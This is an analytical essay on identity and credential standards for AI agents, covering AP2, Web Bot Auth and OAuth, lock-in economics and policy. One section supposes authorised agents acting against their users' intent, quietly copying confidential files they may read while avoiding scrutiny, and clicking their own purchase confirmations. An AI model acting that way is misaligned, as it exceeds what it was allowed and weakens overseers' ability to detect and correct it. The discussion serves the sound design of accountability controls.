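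AIMS comes closest to covering all three, as long as the agent stays inside one company. The employer issues the credential, runs the services and keeps the logs, so it can make its own systems act on a signal and can match the agent to an employee. Most of these abilities weaken when the agent visits the airline. AAuth does better for people without an employer behind them, but the airline needs the person server to trace anything.

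AP2 leaves the best evidence about a single purchase and is poor at stopping the next one. Web Bot Auth lets a site turn away an operator immediately, but the site learns nothing about who wanted the purchase. The two could work together, but someone would have to connect them, because a bank that cancels Ana's mandate doesn't also cancel her agent's login at the airline.

### Authorised agents that behave badly

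A sceptic could accept all this and still object that it misses the main danger. The OpenID Foundation group notes that agents may pursue goals their users never intended, even without an attacker. Such an agent would pass every check because it has a valid credential and stays within its permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise say their audit system cannot solve the problem of alignment, which is getting a model to pursue the goals people intend.

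The OpenID Foundation's group argues that even a model that resists every malicious instruction can do harm if it has excessive permissions or credentials that nobody can audit. Identity standards limit what a bad decision can affect, and they let whoever notices it cut the agent off without locking out its user. Records also give companies a reason to supervise their agents, because the companies may have to pay for damage traced to those agents.

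This is convincing for mistakes that somebody notices in time to undo, such as a wrongly booked seat. It is much less convincing for an agent that copies confidential files it is allowed to read. The copies remain after the employer revokes the credential, and a careful agent may give nobody a reason to check the log. Overseers of such an agent need a way to judge its behaviour while it is working, which a credential doesn't provide.

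The airline can leave fare searches open to everyone and require a credential for purchases, which stops an agent without one from buying. But an agent in Ana's browser uses her login, so it needs no credential of its own. Asking her for a fresh confirmation, as Loosemore recommends, may not help, because an agent that controls her browser might be able to click the button itself.

Stolen credentials can make the records misleading. If a thief takes over the agent's machine and uses it to sign requests, as the intruder did at DigiNotar, every record will name Ana's agent. The airline would hold her employer responsible for bookings that neither she nor the agent made, and the employer would need other evidence, such as its own network logs, to show that someone broke in.

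## How early standards become hard to replace

Web Bot Auth has no field for the principal, and AP2 has no way to record that one agent hired another. While these designs are young, a new draft can add either feature. Once thousands of companies have built on a protocol, each has a reason to wait for the others before changing its software. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with typewriters and railways as examples.

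### A model with two standards

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can settle a contest between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose developers choose one after another between two credential standards, A and B. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from Arthur, and with a and b as the numbers of existing users, the standards are worth:

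| Developer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Leans towards B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At first every developer picks their favourite, so the lead shifts at random, with each standard equally likely to gain the next user. A developer who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 + 0.1a from A and 8 + 0.1b from B, where a and b are the numbers of users each standard already has. That developer will therefore choose B once it leads by more than 20 users. If A has 40 users and B has 61, for example, the developer gets 14 from A and 14.1 from B. From then on every developer chooses B, and each choice adds to its lead. A wins in the same way if it gets 21 users ahead first. It takes about 440 choices on average for one standard to get that far ahead, and each is equally likely to win.

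Suppose a government decides that it prefers A when B already leads by 60. Developers who lean towards A now get 4 less from it than from B, so a subsidy of 3 would not persuade them to choose A, and the gap grows with each new user of B. At the start, 21 purchases of A in a row would have settled the choice in A's favour. Arthur (1983) concluded in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the outset.

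Neither standard is better for everyone here, so the result isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake in a second version of the model, where every developer values A at 10 + 0.1a and B at 4 + 0.3b, with a and b the numbers of developers who have already chosen each standard. The first developer gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so chooses A. Everyone after that does the same, because A's value rises with each adoption while B's stays at 4. If the first 100 had all chosen B, they would have got 1,885 in total instead of 1,495. Bearer tokens and proof of possession may differ in a similar way, since a bearer token is convenient from the first day and a key-bound token protects people only at services that check it.

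The developers in Arthur's model can't wait, and they don't consider what others will do later. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) instead models customers who pay more for a product if they expect many others to use it, so a firm can become dominant because people expected it to. The list of 60 companies behind AP2's launch can therefore help AP2 by raising expectations of adoption, whether or not those companies ever handle many mandates.

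Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when compatibility would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Farrell and Klemperer, reviewing this kind of competition in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, think firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry won't get stuck with an inferior standard if its firms all want the same thing and know it. It can get stuck if each firm is unsure whether the others would follow it in switching to a better one. Standards meetings are slow, but they can help because they are one of the few places where a company can find out.

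### Typewriters, coal wagons and the sceptics

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, when rival keyboards were also on sale. When touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on QWERTY. This gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY.

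David attributes this lock-in to three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and people could not easily recover what they had invested in learning it. The third condition mattered because typewriter makers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain. The makers therefore adopted QWERTY just as better machines were removing the jamming problem it was meant to reduce.

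Agent developers are in roughly the same position as typewriter makers, who could change a keyboard more easily than typists could relearn one. Developers can often support another login method by updating a library, whereas an airline may have to change a login system that dozens of its other programs use. Agents will therefore tend to use whatever login methods services already accept, including passwords.

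The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in does much harm. They showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were unreliable, and cited studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at 2% to 6%. Puffert reports a later estimate of about 10%, but accepts that retraining everyone would probably cost more than it gained, which would make staying with QWERTY sensible. In a 2009 laboratory study, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also found no lock-in to an inferior product. They concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

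Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that somebody who can see a better standard will find a way to profit from it. In the second version of Arthur's model, the owner of B could pay the first 20 developers a total of about 63 to choose it. After that, B would be at least as attractive as A without any payment. The payments would be much smaller than the 390 that the first 100 developers would gain. But this requires an owner who knows that B will be better and can charge later users for it. Nobody owns an open IETF standard in that sense, and nobody yet knows which agent protocols will work well.

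Answering the objection requires showing that a better alternative was available, that its benefits exceeded the full cost of switching, and that people still didn't switch. The small coal wagons on Britain's railways come close to meeting this test. According to research that Puffert describes, larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, the railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the old wagons were gone. Britain replaced them after it nationalised the coal and railway industries. Even this case isn't conclusive, because nobody worked out what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier.

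For agent credentials, comparable evidence would include the losses a format causes and the cost of converting the services that use it. OAuth provides only part of that evidence. The Drift theft shows the kind of harm that stolen bearer tokens can do, and DPoP is a working alternative, but no one seems to have estimated the cost of a general conversion. OAuth therefore shows that a widely used standard changes slowly, but it doesn't prove that users would be better off switching.

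### Which choices are hardest to undo

Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, collects lessons from earlier changes to internet protocols. A change is easiest when the benefits go to whoever bears the costs, and when a company that changes alone still gains something. If a company gains only after many others have moved, it usually delays. A rough way to rank design choices is therefore to count who has to act before a change does any good. From easiest to hardest, the order is probably:

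| Choice | Who has to change | Can old and new coexist? |
|---|---|---|
| How apps register | One app and one service at a time | Yes |
| An additional token field | The issuer and the services that use the field | Yes, if other services can safely ignore it |
| Whose trust list to follow | Every service on the old list's side, and the agents that need a place on the new one | Yes, at the cost of keeping two lists |
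| What an identifier names | Issuers, services and anyone with logs or access rules based on it | Only with translation, which may be impossible |
| A principal or revocation notice that nobody passes on | Every company between the principal and the service | Yes, but one company can break the chain |

Registration methods are relatively easy to replace because an app can support several and use whichever one a service offers, as MCP apps do. But Thaler warns that running two mechanisms gives an attacker twice as much to attack, and that the attacker can choose the weaker one or pretend not to understand the stronger one.

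How hard it is to add a field to a token depends on what the field contains. A service can ignore an unfamiliar field that gives the agent's version number, but it can't safely ignore one that limits spending, which is why AP2 rejects mandates with unfamiliar limits.

Browser makers have shown that trust lists are easy to edit, but replacing one is hard. If an airline relied on Visa or Cloudflare to decide which agents to accept, it could leave only by switching to another list, which might not include the agents its customers use.

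Changing what an identifier means is harder than changing its syntax. According to Thaler, software can often translate between identifiers that differ in syntax, but almost never between those that differ in meaning. For example, a program can turn a SPIFFE name into a web address, but it can't turn a product's name into the name of one running copy, because the product's name doesn't identify a particular copy.

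The last row combines all these problems. Suppose the ticket seller never passes on any reference to Ana. The airline can add a field for her, but it stays empty until the seller also changes its software, which would mostly benefit others. The airline likewise has to process revocation notices that mainly protect Ana's employer. A later standard also can't fill in the gaps in old logs.

Including too much information can also be a lasting mistake. If agents start by sending every website the same identifier for their user, dropping the field from a later version won't delete what data brokers have already collected. A field that can hold an encrypted name or a different pseudonym for each company leaves more options open than a universal identifier or no field at all.

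### Extension points that stop working

Designers often deal with uncertainty by leaving room for additions to a protocol. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) warns that the ability to make additions may be lost if nobody uses it. Programmers test their software against the messages it receives, so mistakes in handling other messages go unnoticed, sometimes for years.

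TLS, which encrypts web connections, had a sensible way to introduce new versions. The browser sent the highest version number it supported, and the server chose the highest version they shared. But so many servers and network devices failed when they received an unfamiliar version number that the designers of TLS 1.3 had to invent a different method.

Browsers use another TLS field to name the site they are requesting. The field's designers allowed for several types of name, but nobody standardised a second. Software now handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another type.

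The same could happen to OAuth's "act" field. One "act" field can contain another, so a token can name both the ticket seller's agent and Ana's agent, which acted before it. If tokens name only one actor for the next five years, some services will probably ignore a second actor or reject any token that includes one.

Email headers, which mail programs rely on for basic delivery, have stayed easy to extend because new kinds appear all the time, so the programs have to cope with ones they don't recognise. Where real additions are rare, engineers can imitate them with a technique called grease, in which software occasionally sends a meaningless value from a reserved set. A recipient that can't tolerate the value fails early, while the fault is still easy to fix.

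Grease would need some adaptation for agents, because it is designed for recipients that should ignore unknown values, whereas a payment provider has to refuse a mandate with an unknown limit. A test could send the provider a mandate with a made-up limit and check that the provider refuses it. Services could similarly revoke a dummy agent every week and check that its next request fails. Thomson and Pauly caution that grease exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism. It also couldn't show that a service would handle a real chain of agents correctly.

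Long-standing problems can be fixed, but it takes a lot of work. Some servers in the domain name system mishandled its extension mechanism, and other software had worked around them for years. In 2019 the makers of that software removed the workaround on an agreed date, known as a flag day. The change took an enormous effort to coordinate, and it made a small number of sites unreachable for most people.

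### Who is choosing now

Engineers whose employers sell login systems, cloud services or AI models make many of the early choices in the draft standards they write. They know the practical problems, and many of them write for open standards bodies, but few people have time to review their drafts, as the June meeting of the OAuth group showed.

Payment networks and content delivery networks make a less visible choice when they decide which agents to list. Katz and Shapiro's result suggests that the largest networks tend to have the least reason to make their lists interchangeable. Even so, Cloudflare's engineers have helped propose a common format for lists of agents' keys, and Visa and Mastercard are working on compatibility.

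In the United States, NIST could influence the outcome without making rules. NIST (2026) published its concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. It asked, among other things, which standards are already used by organisations for agents, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

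NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST is reviewing further feedback as it arrives. It still calls the project a potential one and has not yet posted a draft description there.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the plan is to build a demonstration from commercially available products and publish a practical guide. Companies would be free to ignore the guide, but many buyers would probably see the products in it as a safe choice, which could help those products outsell competitors. Using existing products makes the advice practical, but it also favours established vendors. The first round covers agents inside a company, so it won't help the airline decide which outside agents to trust.

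Other governments have mostly addressed related problems, and the EU, Singapore and China do not appear to have made one credential format compulsory for agents in general. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. EU countries are also due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, but these identify people and organisations, not agents. Singapore's voluntary governance framework for agents, published in January 2026, advises giving each agent its own identity and linking it to someone accountable. China's standards bodies have been working on technical standards for connecting agents, including identity codes for them.

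### The costs of haste and delay

People keep giving agents their passwords while standards bodies deliberate. NIST expects consumers to continue doing this unless the secure method is also easy, and notes that FIDO's work on authenticators for agents is at an early stage. In the meantime, passwords and long-lived API keys gain users and companies build products around them, which makes these methods harder to replace.

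Waiting can also produce several incompatible standards. North American railways had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s. Many engineers would now prefer a wider gauge than the usual one, but Puffert considers the variety of gauges a cause of much more inefficiency than the narrowness of the common one. North America soon settled on a single gauge. Spain kept its own and has not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost.

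Nuclear power shows the risk of choosing a design in haste. The dominant type of reactor was first designed for submarines, and during the Cold War it was politically more important to show a peaceful use for nuclear technology than to find the best design. Engineers then learned so much about that type that it remained the rational choice. According to one study Puffert cites, other designs might have proved better if they had been developed as much.

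The comparison with railway gauges fits better when strangers' systems have to connect, as when the airline checks an agent it has never seen. In that case, one imperfect common format may serve both sides better than five good ones. The comparison with the reactor fits better where nobody has much experience, as with written missions or long chains of sub-agents. Neither worry is very serious inside a single company, because the employer can replace its own tokens whenever it likes.

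### Ways to keep a way out

Setting an expiry date for a standard, or for one of its features, lets everyone know when they need to have moved off it, and this works if somebody can enforce the date. Thaler's example is US television, where a regulator set 12 June 2009 as the end of analogue broadcasting. Google can similarly set an end date for root certificates in Chrome. An IETF draft formally expires after six months, but services can keep using it, as Facebook did with an old version of OAuth. Where nobody can enforce a date, Thaler suggests using a condition instead, such as use falling below a stated level. Researchers could measure use for public MCP servers by scanning the internet, but not for tokens inside companies.

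Accepting several issuers from the start reduces the power of any one of them. It also keeps software flexible in the way Thomson and Pauly recommend, because a service that handles two issuers every day can't be written as if there were only one. The danger is that each issuer may be able to vouch for anyone, as DigiNotar could for any site under the web's certificate system. Limiting each issuer to its own customers, as Carleton's design does, avoids most of that risk.

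Algorithms need replacing too, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the signatures most of these protocols use. Naming the algorithm in each credential is simple, but software may still fail when a new one is named, as some TLS software did when it received new values in the field for signature methods. A service should therefore accept a second algorithm in ordinary use well before it needs one. It should also be able to switch off the first, because attackers will use the weaker algorithm for as long as the service accepts both.

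Exportable identities would let Ana change providers without starting again. In AAuth, an agent's identifier ends in its provider's domain, so an agent that moves gets a new name, and services that dealt with it under the old one treat it as a new agent. Mobile phone customers in the United States had a similar problem until 2003, when regulators required carriers to let them keep their numbers when they switched. An export rule for agents would probably need similar pressure, because the providers with the most customers have the most to lose. The rule would do less for accountability, since the owner of an agent with a bad record could change providers and leave the record behind.

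Governments also buy a lot of software, and in Arthur's model a few early purchases can decide which technology wins. This makes purchasing conditions powerful and risky. In 1990, the US government began requiring federal agencies to buy networking products that supported OSI, an official rival to the internet's protocols. Agencies largely kept using the internet's protocols, which already worked and had more users, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A condition that names no protocol is safer, such as asking a vendor to demonstrate that it can revoke an agent, trace one of the agent's purchases to a responsible person, and move the agent's identity to a competitor's system.
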